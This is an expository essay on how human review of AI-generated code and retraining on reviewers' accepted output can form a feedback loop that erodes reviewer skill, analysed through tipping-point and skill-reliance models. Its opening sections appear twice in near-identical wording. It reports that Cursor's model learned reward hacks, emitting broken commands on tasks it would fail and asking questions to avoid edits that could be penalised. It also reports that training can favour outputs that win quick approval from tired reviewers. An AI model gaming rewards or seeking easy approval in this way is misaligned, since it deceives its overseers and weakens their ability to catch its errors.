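# Tipping thresholds in coupled models of reviewer skill and model error

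## How human review and AI training form a loop

In human review of AI, people check a system's output before anyone acts on it. For instance, a programmer reads the code an AI proposes and fixes or rejects what is wrong. In some products, the developer also trains the next version of the AI on what reviewers accept and change, so the reviewers affect the system they check. The system also affects the reviewers, because people who rely on an AI do less of the work themselves and may lose some of their ability to judge it. Mathematicians call a set of quantities that change one another over time a dynamical system. Some dynamical systems have tipping thresholds, points past which a small change leads to a very different long-run outcome, and people worry that the loop between reviewers and AI might have one.

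Tencent Cloud, the cloud-computing business of China's Tencent, runs the training part of such a loop. More than 10,000 people there use its coding assistant every day, sending an average of 273 requests each. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe how they turn these requests into training data. When the assistant proposes code at the cursor, the software records the lines on either side. The developer accepts the proposal, edits it or types something else. Once the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding lines, the software takes whatever is now between the recorded lines as the right answer, trims it, and trains the model to produce it. Over five months, the share of suggestions developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

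An accepted suggestion is one that a developer let stand, which is a close but imperfect sign that it is correct. Dong and colleagues concede that the final code may be a "compromise", such as a quick hack. Their automatic filter looks for broken syntax, inconsistent variables and exposed passwords, so a logic error in code that runs could well get past it. They did not test whether the developers became better or worse at spotting faults.

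Other companies have similar arrangements. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. GitHub says the data include suggestions that users accepted or modified, and exclude data from business customers. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a much shorter cycle. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards for training, and can ship a new version as often as every five hours.

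### From reliance to training data

Reliance is the fraction of the AI's outputs that reviewers accept without examining them independently. The remainder is the checking share, *h*. Suppose a developer first checks nine suggestions in ten, finds them mostly fine, and some months later checks three in ten. The developer now gets a third as much practice at finding faults as before.

Less practice should then lower reviewer skill, *s*, the probability that a reviewer who checks a faulty item without help finds the fault. I say "should" advisedly

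## How human review and AI training form a loop

In human review of AI, people check a system's output before anyone acts on it. For example, a programmer reads the code an AI proposes and fixes or rejects what is wrong. In some products, the developer also trains the next version of the AI on what reviewers accept and change, so the reviewers influence the system they check. Reviewers who rely on the AI, in turn, do less of the work themselves and may lose some of their ability to judge it. Mathematicians call a set of quantities that change one another over time a dynamical system. Some dynamical systems have tipping thresholds, points past which a small push leads to a very different long-run outcome, and the worry is that human review might be such a system.

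Tencent Cloud, the cloud-computing business of the Chinese company Tencent, runs the training part of such a loop. More than 10,000 people there use its coding assistant every day, each sending an average of 273 requests a day. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this traffic becomes training data. When the assistant proposes code, the software records the lines before and after the cursor. The developer then accepts the proposal, edits it or types something else. Once the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding lines, the software takes the code now between those lines as the right answer, trims it, and trains the model to produce it. Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

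An accepted suggestion is one that a developer let stand, which is close to, but not the same as, a correct one. Dong and colleagues concede that the final code may be a "compromise", such as a quick hack. Their automatic filter checks for broken syntax, inconsistent variables and exposed passwords, so it could well miss a logic error in code that runs. They did not test whether the developers became better or worse at spotting faults.

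Other companies have similar arrangements. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. GitHub says the data include suggestions that users accepted or modified, and exclude data from business customers. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a much shorter cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards for training and can ship a new version as often as every five hours.

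### From reliance to training data

Reliance is the fraction of the AI's outputs that reviewers accept without examining them independently. The remaining fraction is the checking share, *h*. Suppose a developer checks nine suggestions in ten at first, finds them mostly fine, and some months later checks only three in ten. The developer now gets a third as much practice at finding faults.

Less practice should then lower reviewer skill, *s*, the probability that a reviewer who checks a faulty item without help finds the fault. The evidence for this link is suggestive. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites colonoscopy and aviation, where unaided performance weakened under routine automation, though those findings don't isolate the cause. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and described a "paradox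 of supervision", in which supervising its AI model, Claude, requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. Some of the staff were unworried. One expected the skills to come back if they ever mattered again, and another doubted that coding would return to the way it was. The second reply doesn't fully address the problem, because somebody has to recognise faults in the code even if nobody writes it by hand. Anthropic's evidence is also self-reported, by staff who answered their employer under their own names.

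The catch rate, *q*, is the fraction of the AI's errors that review finds. It equals *h* times *s*, as long as faulty items are as likely to be checked as sound ones. In an invented example, the AI produces 1,000 outputs, and 100 are wrong. Reviewers who check half of the outputs with a skill of 0.8 have a catch rate of 0.4, so they find 40 errors and let 60 through. If the share they check falls to 0.3 and their skill to 0.6, the catch rate drops to 0.18 and they let 82 errors through, even though the AI makes no more errors than before.

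In a pipeline like Tencent Cloud's, each missed error then deprives training of a correction and also adds the faulty code as an example of what to produce. A pipeline that trained only on reviewers' corrections would just lose the correction. The reviewers, who have found only 18 errors where they used to find 40, have some reason to think the AI has improved, and may check even less. This growing reliance can cause trouble even without retraining. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model in which skill and reliance alone produce two stable outcomes.

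### Bainbridge's operators

Bainbridge (1983) made the human half of this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, which is about people who supervise automatic control in industrial plants and includes some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skills deteriorate without use. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge of the plant that they rarely use, and they develop that knowledge only through use and feedback. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one by the time something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over.

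Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators could not inherit. If so, a plant or a software team can look safe for years because of expertise it no longer produces. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

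Her control systems did not learn from their operators, though, so a decline in an operator's skill did not change the machine itself.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the other half of the loop, without equations, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and they often judge agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) by how users behave, including how often users disapprove. An alert reviewer may scrutinise an agent's plan and withhold approval, while a tired one may approve it quickly because the rationale reads fluently. If training counts quick approvals as success, it favours outputs that win them, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This happens even if no developer intends it, as long as approval is an unreliable sign that an output would be found correct under careful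 scrutiny.

In the chain of links above, the AI gets worse because errors go uncorrected. In the account by Mitchell and colleagues, its errors can also become harder to see, so *s* falls even for a reviewer who has forgotten nothing.

They call the loop "potential" and give no example of anyone observing all of it. Cursor's experience is a partial example. Its model learned to produce broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the pipeline discarded those examples and so never penalised them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get past real users than past a benchmark, so each one becomes a bug report. That seems right for failures that users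 notice. Other faults have to be caught by something that doesn't depend on users' alertness, such as the test suites Cursor runs before each release.

### What a tipping threshold is

Shallow lakes are a standard example of a system that tips, and a one-variable model is enough to show how. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, describe lakes that stay clear while nutrients build up in the water and then turn murky abruptly. Let *x* be the murkiness of the water and *a* the rate at which nutrients flow in. With round numbers in place of the constants in their minimal model (they describe no real lake), murkiness changes at the rate

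dx/dt = a − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

The inflow makes the lake murkier, and the lake clears at a rate equal to its murkiness, *x*. The last term represents nutrients that the lake recycles internally. It is close to zero in clear water and rises towards 1 once *x* passes 1. Murkiness is the **state variable**, the quantity whose change over time the equation describes. The inflow is a **parameter**, which is held fixed while *x* changes.

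When *a* is 0.5, the right-hand side is zero at three values of *x*: about 0.50, exactly 1, and about 1.45. Each is an **equilibrium**, a state in which nothing changes. A lake that starts below 1, say at 0.9, moves to 0.50 and ends up clear, while one that starts above 1, say at 1.1, moves to 1.45 and ends up murky. Those two equilibria are **stable**, meaning that small disturbances die out. The equilibrium at 1 is unstable and separates two **basins of attraction**, the ranges of starting values that lead to each stable state. Scheffer and colleagues picture this as a ball on hilly ground, with a valley for each stable state and a hilltop between them.

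The diagram plots inflow on the horizontal axis and the lake's equilibrium murkiness on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the left as a low line of clear states, which ends at an inflow of about 0.66. There it bends back and rises leftwards through the unstable states to an inflow of about 0.39, then bends again and continues to the right as a high line of murky states. Between 0.39 and 0.66, the lake can be either clear or murky.

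As the inflow rises slowly from 0.3, murkiness increases to nearly 0.8. Just past an inflow of 0.66, the low line ends and murkiness jumps to about 1.6. Lowering the inflow to 0.6 doesn't clear the water, because the murky state exists there too. The inflow has to drop below 0.39 before the water clears. This is called **hysteresis**, in which a shift persists after the change that caused it is undone. Scheffer and colleagues show it in measurements from Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, where the water plants collapsed at high phosphorus levels and came back only at much lower ones.

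A **tipping threshold** can be a parameter value, like the inflow of 0.66, or a state, like *x* = 1 when the inflow is 0.5. In the second case, a storm that stirs up enough mud to push *x* past 1 tips the lake even though the inflow hasn't changed. In *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) prefer to use the term loosely, for any case where runaway change beyond a threshold carries a system to a new state, and find the mathematical definitions too narrow. The loose usage is fine for conversation, but it leaves open whether the system returns along the same path, which somebody running a review process would most want to know.

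Changing the exponent in the equation from 8 to 3 removes the fold, so each inflow has a single equilibrium. The curve is still steep near an inflow of 0.46, where murkiness rises about six times as fast as the inflow, and a handful of noisy measurements could easily look like a jump. But when the inflow falls, the lake recovers along the same curve. For two stable states to exist, the recycling term must somewhere rise faster with *x* than the clearing does. It rises up to twice as fast with an exponent of 8, but at most 0.84 times as fast with an exponent of 3.

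*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models human cognition, data quality and AI capability together and reports a critical level of reliance on AI. In the simulation, this is the level at which data quality falls most steeply, on a graph where all three quantities decline smoothly. With the relations used in the simulation, the equations are linear for any fixed level of reliance. They therefore have only one equilibrium, which is stable at every level of reliance above zero, so the steep decline is not a tipping threshold.

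### Three regimes of review

Wu and colleagues also sort the possible futures into three kinds: human and AI abilities grow together, settle into a fragile balance, or degenerate. For review, it also helps to sort them by what the people in charge can see, which requires two more quantities. True error, *e*, is the fraction of the AI's outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. Seen error, *v*, is the fraction of all outputs that are wrong and caught by review, so it equals *q* times *e*.

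In **stable oversight**, review recovers from disturbances and keeps true error low. A busy month may reduce the share of outputs that reviewers check and let faults into training, but afterwards the reviewers return to their old habits and correct the faults they missed. The definition requires low error as well as recovery because an arrangement can be stable with a third of its outputs wrong.

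In **undetected drift**, true error rises while seen error stays level or falls. In the earlier invented example, the team's catch rate fell from 0.4 to 0.18. If the AI's errors also rise from 100 to 150 per 1,000 outputs, the team goes from finding 40 of them to finding 27. That looks like an improvement of about a third, but the true error rate has risen by half. Mitchell and colleagues similarly warn that a falling rate of disagreement with an agent may reflect acquiescence rather than a better agent. Drift can happen without a threshold. It can level off at a worse equilibrium, or it can be the early stage of a decline that continues until review has stopped working.

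In that worse outcome, **runaway entrenchment**, falling skill increases reliance on the AI and rising reliance further reduces skill, until review no longer corrects the AI. A manager who finds out can order everyone to check everything, which raises the checking share by the next morning. Skill doesn't recover that quickly, so a large part of the extra checking finds nothing. Whether the team then recovers on its own depends on whether the system has hysteresis, which can't be determined from a chart of the decline.

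### Lost skill, deference and lack of time

A team that has stopped finding errors may not have lost any skill. Gan and Gan distinguish among a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated, one who defers to the aid, and an expert who has not followed the current situation. Deference is common among capable people. Gan and Gan cite research in which experts also followed an imperfect aid's wrong advice, and training or instructions did not prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

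Reviewers also lack time. Agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Bainbridge had already pointed out that a person cannot check in real time whether a faster computer is following its rules. She also noted that plant operators came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer with a long queue and thirty seconds per item has no time to do the same.

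Deference and lack of time mostly lower the checking share, because a reviewer who glances at an item with the AI's answer already in mind is hardly examining it independently. Lost skill lowers *s*. One way to tell these causes apart is to give reviewers items with known faults, hide the AI's verdict and allow plenty of time. Reviewers who have lost the skill will still miss the faults, while deferential or overworked reviewers should find them. If the verdict is then shown again and the time limit stays generous, overworked reviewers should still do well, while deferential ones should miss more faults.

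The remedies also differ. A lighter workload helps an overworked team immediately but does little for one that trusts the AI too much. Lost skill returns only with practice, and may not return at all. The three problems don't stay separate for long, because reviewers who are too busy or too trusting to check are also not practising, so a long enough period of low *h* can lower *s*.

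## Modelling skill and reliance when the AI does not change

If nobody retrains the AI, its error rate stays constant and only the reviewers change. Several groups have modelled this case, and the thresholds they report come from equations and simulations rather than observations of real teams.

Most of these models describe people who either do a task themselves or hand it to an AI, so skill means how well they do the task alone. They can be read as models of review if an output that a reviewer examines independently counts as a task done alone, and one that goes through unexamined counts as a task handed over. The match is loose, because writing code and finding the fault in someone else's code are related but different skills.

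### Reliance held fixed

Take a reviewer whose manager sets the checking share, *h*. Practice pulls the reviewer's skill, *s*, up towards 1. Disuse pulls it down towards the **skill floor**, *f*, the level it reaches if the reviewer never practises. The simplest equation with both effects is

ds/dt = g h (1 − s) − d (1 − h)(s − f)

Here *g* is the speed of learning and *d* is the speed of forgetting. Learning slows as skill nears 1, because there is less left to learn, and forgetting slows near the floor. For any fixed *h* between 0 and 1, the right-hand side falls linearly as *s* rises. It is therefore zero at exactly one value of *s*, and skill moves to that value wherever it starts.

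Suppose learning and forgetting are equally fast and the floor is 0.2. A developer who checks nine suggestions in ten settles at a skill of 0.92, and one who checks three in ten settles at 0.44. The catch rate falls from 0.83 to 0.13, so the developer checks a third as many items and finds about a sixth as many of the errors. The loss is serious, but it involves no tipping threshold. Each small cut in checking lowers skill slightly, and if the manager restores checking to nine in ten, skill climbs back to 0.92.

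### Reliance that follows performance

Many reviewers decide for themselves how much to check, and they are likely to check less when the AI seems to be doing well. Huang and Vishnoi add this response. Write *r* for reliance (that is, 1 − *h*) and *A* for the AI's skill, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the person's. Work done with skill *s* has a cost of (1 − *s*)², so perfect work costs nothing. With some letters changed to match the equation above, their model is

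ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − r)(1 − s) − d r s]

dr/dt = κ r(1 − r)[(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]

The first term in the skill equation's bracket is practice, the share of the work the person still does multiplied by what is left to learn. The second is forgetting, which on its own would bring skill down to zero here. The speed of learning is set to 1, which fixes the unit of time. In the reliance equation, the bracket is the cost of the person's own work minus the cost of the AI's. Reliance grows while the AI does better and shrinks while the person does better, at a speed set by κ.

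The factors *s*(1 − *s*) and *r*(1 − *r*) keep both quantities between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi describe the skill factor as a modelling choice and do not claim that people learn in exactly this way. This choice considerably affects whether lost skill comes back.

With *r* fixed, the skill equation again has a single stable equilibrium. To find the equilibria when both quantities move, set both right-hand sides to zero. The factors in front are zero at the four corners, where skill and reliance are each either 0 or 1. Away from the corners and edges, reliance stands still only when *s* equals *A*, and skill then stands still only when

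r = (1 − A)/(1 − A + dA)

In the default case, the AI's skill is 0.5, *d* is 2 and κ is 3. Reliance at this equilibrium is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third.

Two of the corners are stable. At one, the person has full skill and hands nothing over to the AI, and at the other, the person has no skill and hands everything over. The other two corners are unstable. The equilibrium at a skill of 0.5 and a reliance of one third is a **saddle**, and a dividing curve runs through it. If the system starts exactly on the curve, it moves to the saddle, and if it starts to either side, it moves to the stable corner on that side.

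Two people who start near the saddle can move in opposite directions. Both have a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI's, so neither has an immediate reason to change how much they rely on it. One hands over 30% of the work, which makes the skill bracket 0.7 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.05, so their skill rises above the AI's. They then rely on it less, practise more, and gain more skill. The other hands over 40%, which makes the bracket −0.1. Their skill falls below the AI's, they rely on it more, and they end up with no skill. Close to the saddle, a small difference like this doubles about every 1.9 units of time.

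The boundary between the two basins of attraction runs through the saddle and rises from the corner with no skill and no reliance to the corner with full skill and full reliance. Anyone who starts above it ends with no skill, and the less skilled a person is, the less reliance it takes to be above it. In the default case the boundary's slope at the saddle is about 0.96, so the threshold is a reliance of roughly 0.24 for a person with a skill of 0.4 and roughly 0.43 for one with a skill of 0.6. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary is a single rising curve and that skill and reliance can't cycle for ever. They also checked variants of the model, such as ones with several skills or a different measure of cost, mostly by simulation, and found two basins in those too.

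The saddle also determines whether a temporary cap on reliance would have a lasting effect. If a manager caps reliance at 30% and waits for skill to settle, it settles at 0.54. This is on the side of the boundary where the person keeps improving after the cap is lifted. With a cap of 40%, skill settles at 0.43, on the other side of the boundary, and the person slides towards full reliance once the cap is lifted. The threshold is a cap of exactly one third, which is the level of reliance at the saddle. Waiting longer under a looser cap doesn't help.

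### Why a better AI enlarges the low-skill basin

The AI's skill appears only in the reliance equation. A better AI outperforms people at more levels of skill, so reliance grows in cases where it used to shrink, while practice and forgetting work as before. If *A* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8, and its reliance falls from one third to one ninth. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the whole boundary moves down as *A* rises. For any starting point with some reliance and less than full skill, a good enough but still imperfect AI puts the person in the low-skill basin.

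Better AI also makes the problem harder to notice, because the early advantage of using it can last longer. In one plotted case, a person starts with a skill of 0.4, hands over 30% of the work, and uses an AI with a skill of 0.5. The average loss starts at 0.327, compared with 0.36 for the same person without AI. The person's skill rises to about 0.43 before growing reliance makes it fall. In the long run the loss settles at 0.25, the same as the AI's own, whereas without AI it would have gone to zero. The advantage must end by the time the person would have overtaken the AI by working without it, which in this case takes 0.74 units of time. With an AI skill of 0.9, that limit is 10.9 units.

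The speed at which people adjust their reliance, κ, tilts the boundary without moving the saddle. Faster adjustment increases the risk for people less skilled than the AI, because their reliance grows before practice has had time to improve their skill, but it protects people more skilled than the AI, because they stop using it sooner. A firm that frequently publishes comparisons between its staff and its AI might therefore help its experts and harm its trainees.

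The model must be applied to review with some care, because it assumes an outside evaluator who scores everybody's work correctly. Reviewers judge the AI mainly by the errors they find themselves, and a reviewer who misses faults will think the AI is better than it is. Huang and Vishnoi show that overestimating the AI enlarges the low-skill basin, so reviewers may be in more danger of ending up there than the learners in the model.

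A learner who is worse than the AI loses nothing in the short run by handing over a task, but a reviewer who would do the task worse than the AI can still improve the result by finding some of its errors. Reviewers who understand this would keep checking an AI that outperforms them, which the reliance equation does not allow for.

### The reported threshold near 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, report a critical level of AI capability of about 0.85, beyond which human capability collapses abruptly. Their model has the same two ingredients. In the letters used so far, with *K* for the AI's capability, it is

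ds/dt = g(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − r) − d s r

dr/dt = r(1 − r)[w(K − s) + p r]

Reliance responds to the gap between the AI's capability and the person's, with strength *w*, and to how much other people rely on the AI, with strength *p*. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to relearn.

As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, the state of full skill and no reliance competes with the state of no skill and full reliance, and a saddle lies between them. The full-skill state is stable for every *K* below 1, but the saddle moves towards it as *K* approaches 1. They meet at *K* = 1, and the full-skill state loses its stability. The tipping threshold in the equations is therefore *K* = 1, where the AI equals a fully skilled person, and the equilibria do not change qualitatively at *K* = 0.85.

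That figure comes from a simulation in which Park and colleagues gave 100 people random variation in skill and reliance, and made the AI unavailable in 5% of steps. They ran it 50 times for each of 50 values of *K* between 0.50 and 0.99. Average capability at the end was above 0.80 for *K* below 0.80, then fell to 0.594 at 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They define the critical threshold as the value of *K* at which this average falls most steeply.

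Their explanation is that random fluctuations push people over the basin boundary before *K* reaches 1. This can happen, and it would matter in a real organisation, which also has random fluctuations. But every run starts with a skill near 0.8 and a reliance near 0.1, and stops after 200 steps. As *K* rises, the basin boundary moves across the state space and must pass the starting point before *K* reaches 1, which would produce a steep fall even without random fluctuations. A population that started with a skill of 0.95 should withstand a more capable AI than one that started at 0.8, so the value of 0.85 depends partly on where the simulated people began.

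Park and colleagues found that the figure stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the speeds of learning and forgetting, the peer pressure and the range of tasks the AI covers. That is reassuring about those parameters, but it doesn't test the starting point. They call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, and say current evidence supports their rates of skill loss, which they fitted to published studies, rather than the existence of a threshold.

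The 0.85 threshold matters in practice because the paper also compares *K* with benchmark scores. It divides an AI's score by an expert's and caps the result at 1, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If the threshold were literally 0.85, people using these models would have been past the point of collapse for years. Under the equations, however, an AI at 0.96 still leaves a small safe region for people who begin with high skill and low reliance. For tasks on which the AI fully matches an expert, the equations also have only the dependent state left.

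### From one person to a population

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each person works either alone or with AI. Occasionally, a person looks at someone else and is more likely to copy that person's way of working if that person earns more. A few people switch at random.

The payoff from working alone equals the person's skill, which is 1 for a fully skilled person. The payoff from working with AI is *b* − *cx*, where *b* is the basic benefit of the AI, *x* is the fraction of people using it, and *c* is a penalty for everybody producing similar work. Skill rises towards 1 while a person works alone and falls towards the floor at the same rate while they use AI. Average skill in the population therefore follows the simple equation from the start, with *g* equal to *d* and *x* in place of reliance.

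In the simplest version of the theory, people who work alone are no more skilled than the average. The equation for AI use is then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b − cx − s) + m(1 − 2x)

where *m* is the rate of random switching. At equilibrium, average skill is 1 − (1 − *f*)*x*. More AI use has two effects on the bracket. It lowers *s*, which makes AI more attractive by (1 − *f*) per unit of *x*, and it increases the crowding penalty by *c*. Two stable states are possible only when the effect on skill is larger by a margin, namely when 1 − *f* − *c* exceeds 8*m*. The number 8 comes from the random switching, which pulls *x* towards one half and smooths out weak feedback.

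Frigerio and colleagues set the floor at zero, *c* at 0.25 and *m* at 0.002. The model then has two stable states for every *b* between about 0.33 and 0.92. If the AI's benefit rises slowly, few people use it until *b* passes 0.92, when most of the population switches. If the benefit then declines, they keep using it until *b* falls below 0.33. This is the same hysteresis as in the lake, with skill corresponding to clear water.

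The range is much smaller when the model tracks each person's skill. People who work alone have been practising, so they are better than average, and others compare their earnings with the AI's. Their advantage depends on ρ, the speed at which skill changes divided by the speed at which people switch between working alone and using AI. If people switch every few days and skill changes over months, ρ is small and everyone has about the same skill, but if they keep their habits for months, ρ is around 1 or more and the two groups' skill levels diverge.

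The feedback through skill is weaker by a factor of 1 + ρ. With ρ close to 1, two stable states exist only for *b* between about 0.79 and 0.96, and simulations of 4,000 individuals agree. Above a ratio of about 2.8, only one stable state remains. Any model that describes a team by its average skill, including the simple equation above, therefore probably exaggerates the risk of lock-in when the same people do the checking month after month.

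The drawback of this protection is that it can make skill more unequal. In one set of simulations, about 40% of the population uses AI and average skill is about 0.6 throughout. Nearly everybody is close to that average when ρ is 0.03, but most people are either highly skilled or almost unskilled when ρ is about 3.

For a review team, this affects the catch rate as well as fairness, because the skill in *q* = *hs* should be that of the people who do the checking. Suppose a team examines 60% of outputs and average skill is 0.6. Multiplying the two gives a catch rate of 0.36. But if ρ is 3 and the people who check are the ones who have kept practising, their skill is 0.9 by Frigerio and colleagues' formula, and the catch rate is 0.54. The team is also more fragile than its catch rate suggests, because if two or three of those people leave, their colleagues can't replace them.

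The crowding penalty has no obvious counterpart in review, since a fault is worth finding no matter how many other people are finding faults. Without the penalty, only random switching and persistent habits work against lock-in in the model. Frigerio and colleagues make a related point about creative work, where more varied AI output reduces the penalty and so makes widespread use harder to reverse.

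Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) reaches similar conclusions by considering the tool's design. A person keeps a skill only if the tool is transparent enough and they had learnt enough of the skill before relying on the tool. If the tool is too opaque, everyone loses the skill, however good they were. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, by contrast, any imperfect AI leaves some starting points safe. Krakauer also finds that a population can settle into either almost universal dependence or almost universal competence, with a tipping point between them.

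### Getting back from AI

Lambiotte (2026) uses a closely related model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* to ask when a population that relies on AI would return to working without it. If we ignore crowding and random switching, AI-assisted work is worth *b* and a person working alone earns a payoff equal to their skill.

In a population of experts who all earn 1, others imitate a single AI user only if *b* is above 1, meaning that AI does better than expert work. The speeds of learning and forgetting do not affect this threshold.

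Going back to working without AI is harder. If everyone has used AI for so long that no skill is left, a person who stops using it earns almost nothing at first. Their skill grows while they hold out, and so does the chance that others copy them, but they may also give up and resume using AI. Anyone they convert also starts with no skill. The population returns to working without AI if each person who stops converts, on average, more than one other before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens when their skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than *b*.

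If earnings only slightly influence whom people copy, and people reconsider their choice once per unit of time, they give up at a rate of one half. If they relearn at speed *g*, their average skill while holding out is *g*/(*g* + 0.5), which is 0.29 when *g* is 0.2. When earnings matter more, as in Lambiotte's main case, the least skilled give up first, which raises the average, and the threshold is 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold to 0.49.

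A population of experts would therefore not adopt an AI worth 0.6, but people who already depend on it would keep using it. If people lost no skill, both thresholds would be 1.

The speed of forgetting doesn't appear in either threshold. In simulations with 10,000 people, Lambiotte changed the speed of forgetting fourfold and the return threshold stayed at about 0.32. This is because everyone in a fully dependent population has already lost all the skill they can lose, so the speed of the loss no longer matters.

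The speed of forgetting does affect when a population tips into dependence. With *b* at 0.6, the unstable state between the two outcomes lies at 71% AI use when forgetting is slow, 59% when it is as fast as relearning, and 48% when it is twice as fast, so populations that forget quickly tip from a lower level of use. They also tip after a shorter temptation. Lambiotte let 2% of choices be random, raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might do, and then put it back. When skill changed at a rate of 0.2 in both directions, populations recovered after 15 time units at the higher *b* but became locked in after 17. If people reconsider about once a week, that threshold is roughly four months. Populations became locked in after 11 units when forgetting was four times as fast, and after 37 when it was a quarter as fast.

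The speed at which skill fades matters to a manager while the team still has it, because it determines how long the team can stop checking and still recover. Once the team has lost the skill, whether it starts checking again on its own depends on how quickly skill returns.

Lambiotte also found that the outcome depends on who has the skill, not just on the average. Simulated populations that started with the same 70% AI use and average skill of 0.6 could end in opposite states. A given amount of skill counted about three times as much towards a return when it belonged to people working without AI, because AI users' skill kept eroding until they switched. A firm whose best experts have all moved to AI-assisted work may therefore look as skilled as its competitor but be much closer to losing its expertise.

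### When a firm chooses how much to review

In these models reliance drifts as people compare results, but an employer can also choose it. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), Caosun and Aral define an "augmentation trap" as a case in which the equilibrium policy for using AI leaves a worker worse off over a lifetime than having no AI. The trap arises when the decision-maker looks less far ahead than the worker or ignores what the skill is worth to the worker personally. It does not require a second stable state. A firm can deliberately reduce its reviewers' skill, and its output figures may look good throughout the period it considers.

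Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, gives a rule for how much work a firm must send through human review if it wants to keep its people's skill. The setting is expert services such as law and auditing, where a person may have to rescue a job when the AI fails. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ the speed at which people learn from failures, and γ the speed at which they forget. In each period, skill changes by

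(α − s)(1 − π)[φπh − γ(1 − h)]

where α is the highest skill a person can reach, which Bauer sets equal to the AI's capability. In this equation people learn only from the AI's failures, so practice is φπ*h* instead of simply *h*. Skill grows if the bracket is positive, which requires a checking share of more than

γ/(φπ + γ)

This share rises as the failure rate falls. With φ at 1 and γ at 0.02 (values chosen for illustration), people must review 9% of jobs when the AI fails on 20% of them, 29% when it fails on 5%, and 67% when it fails on 1%. A firm that buys a better AI and cuts review in proportion to the errors would do the opposite of what the rule requires.

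In Bauer's model, skill rises to its maximum, α, if the checking share is above the threshold, and falls to the floor if it is below. The same factor, α − *s*, multiplies both learning and forgetting, so the two balance at the same checking share at every skill level. The factor also means that someone at maximum skill never forgets anything, even if they never practise, which is hard to believe.

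If forgetting instead slows down near the floor, as in the simple equation at the start, the threshold disappears. Checking at exactly Bauer's share then keeps skill halfway between the floor and the maximum, and checking a little less lowers skill a little. The share of review needed to hold skill at that halfway point still rises from 9% to 67%.

The strength of this effect in practice depends on whether reviewers learn only from faulty items. They probably also learn something from working through sound ones, especially if they have to decide for themselves that the items are sound. But reviewers who rarely see faults get little practice at recognising them, so some version of the effect seems likely.

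### Skill floors and the way back

These papers all describe some form of lasting skill loss, but they mean different things by it. Much of the difference comes from how far skill can fall in each paper's skill equation and how fast it grows from its lowest point. The table compares how long a person takes to reach a skill of 0.5 after giving up AI completely, with time scaled so that the speed of learning, *g*, is 1.

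| Skill equation | Starting skill | Learning at the start | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | 0 | none | never |
| Huang and Vishnoi | 0.01 | about 1% of full speed | 5.6 |
| Park and colleagues | 0 | 1% of full speed | 4.6 |
| Frigerio and colleagues, floor at 0 | 0 | full speed | 0.7 |
| Lambiotte | 0 | full speed | 0.7 |

Huang and Vishnoi's factor of *s* means that people need skill to gain skill, so somebody with none never gains any, even if the AI disappears. That is a strong assumption for reviewers, who were all beginners once and learnt from somebody. It is more plausible for an organisation in which nobody is left to teach. Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who learn by studying the AI's output, which gives the low-skill state a floor above zero, at β*A*/(β + *d*), where β is the strength of this learning. With β at 1 and the default values, the floor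 is 0.17.

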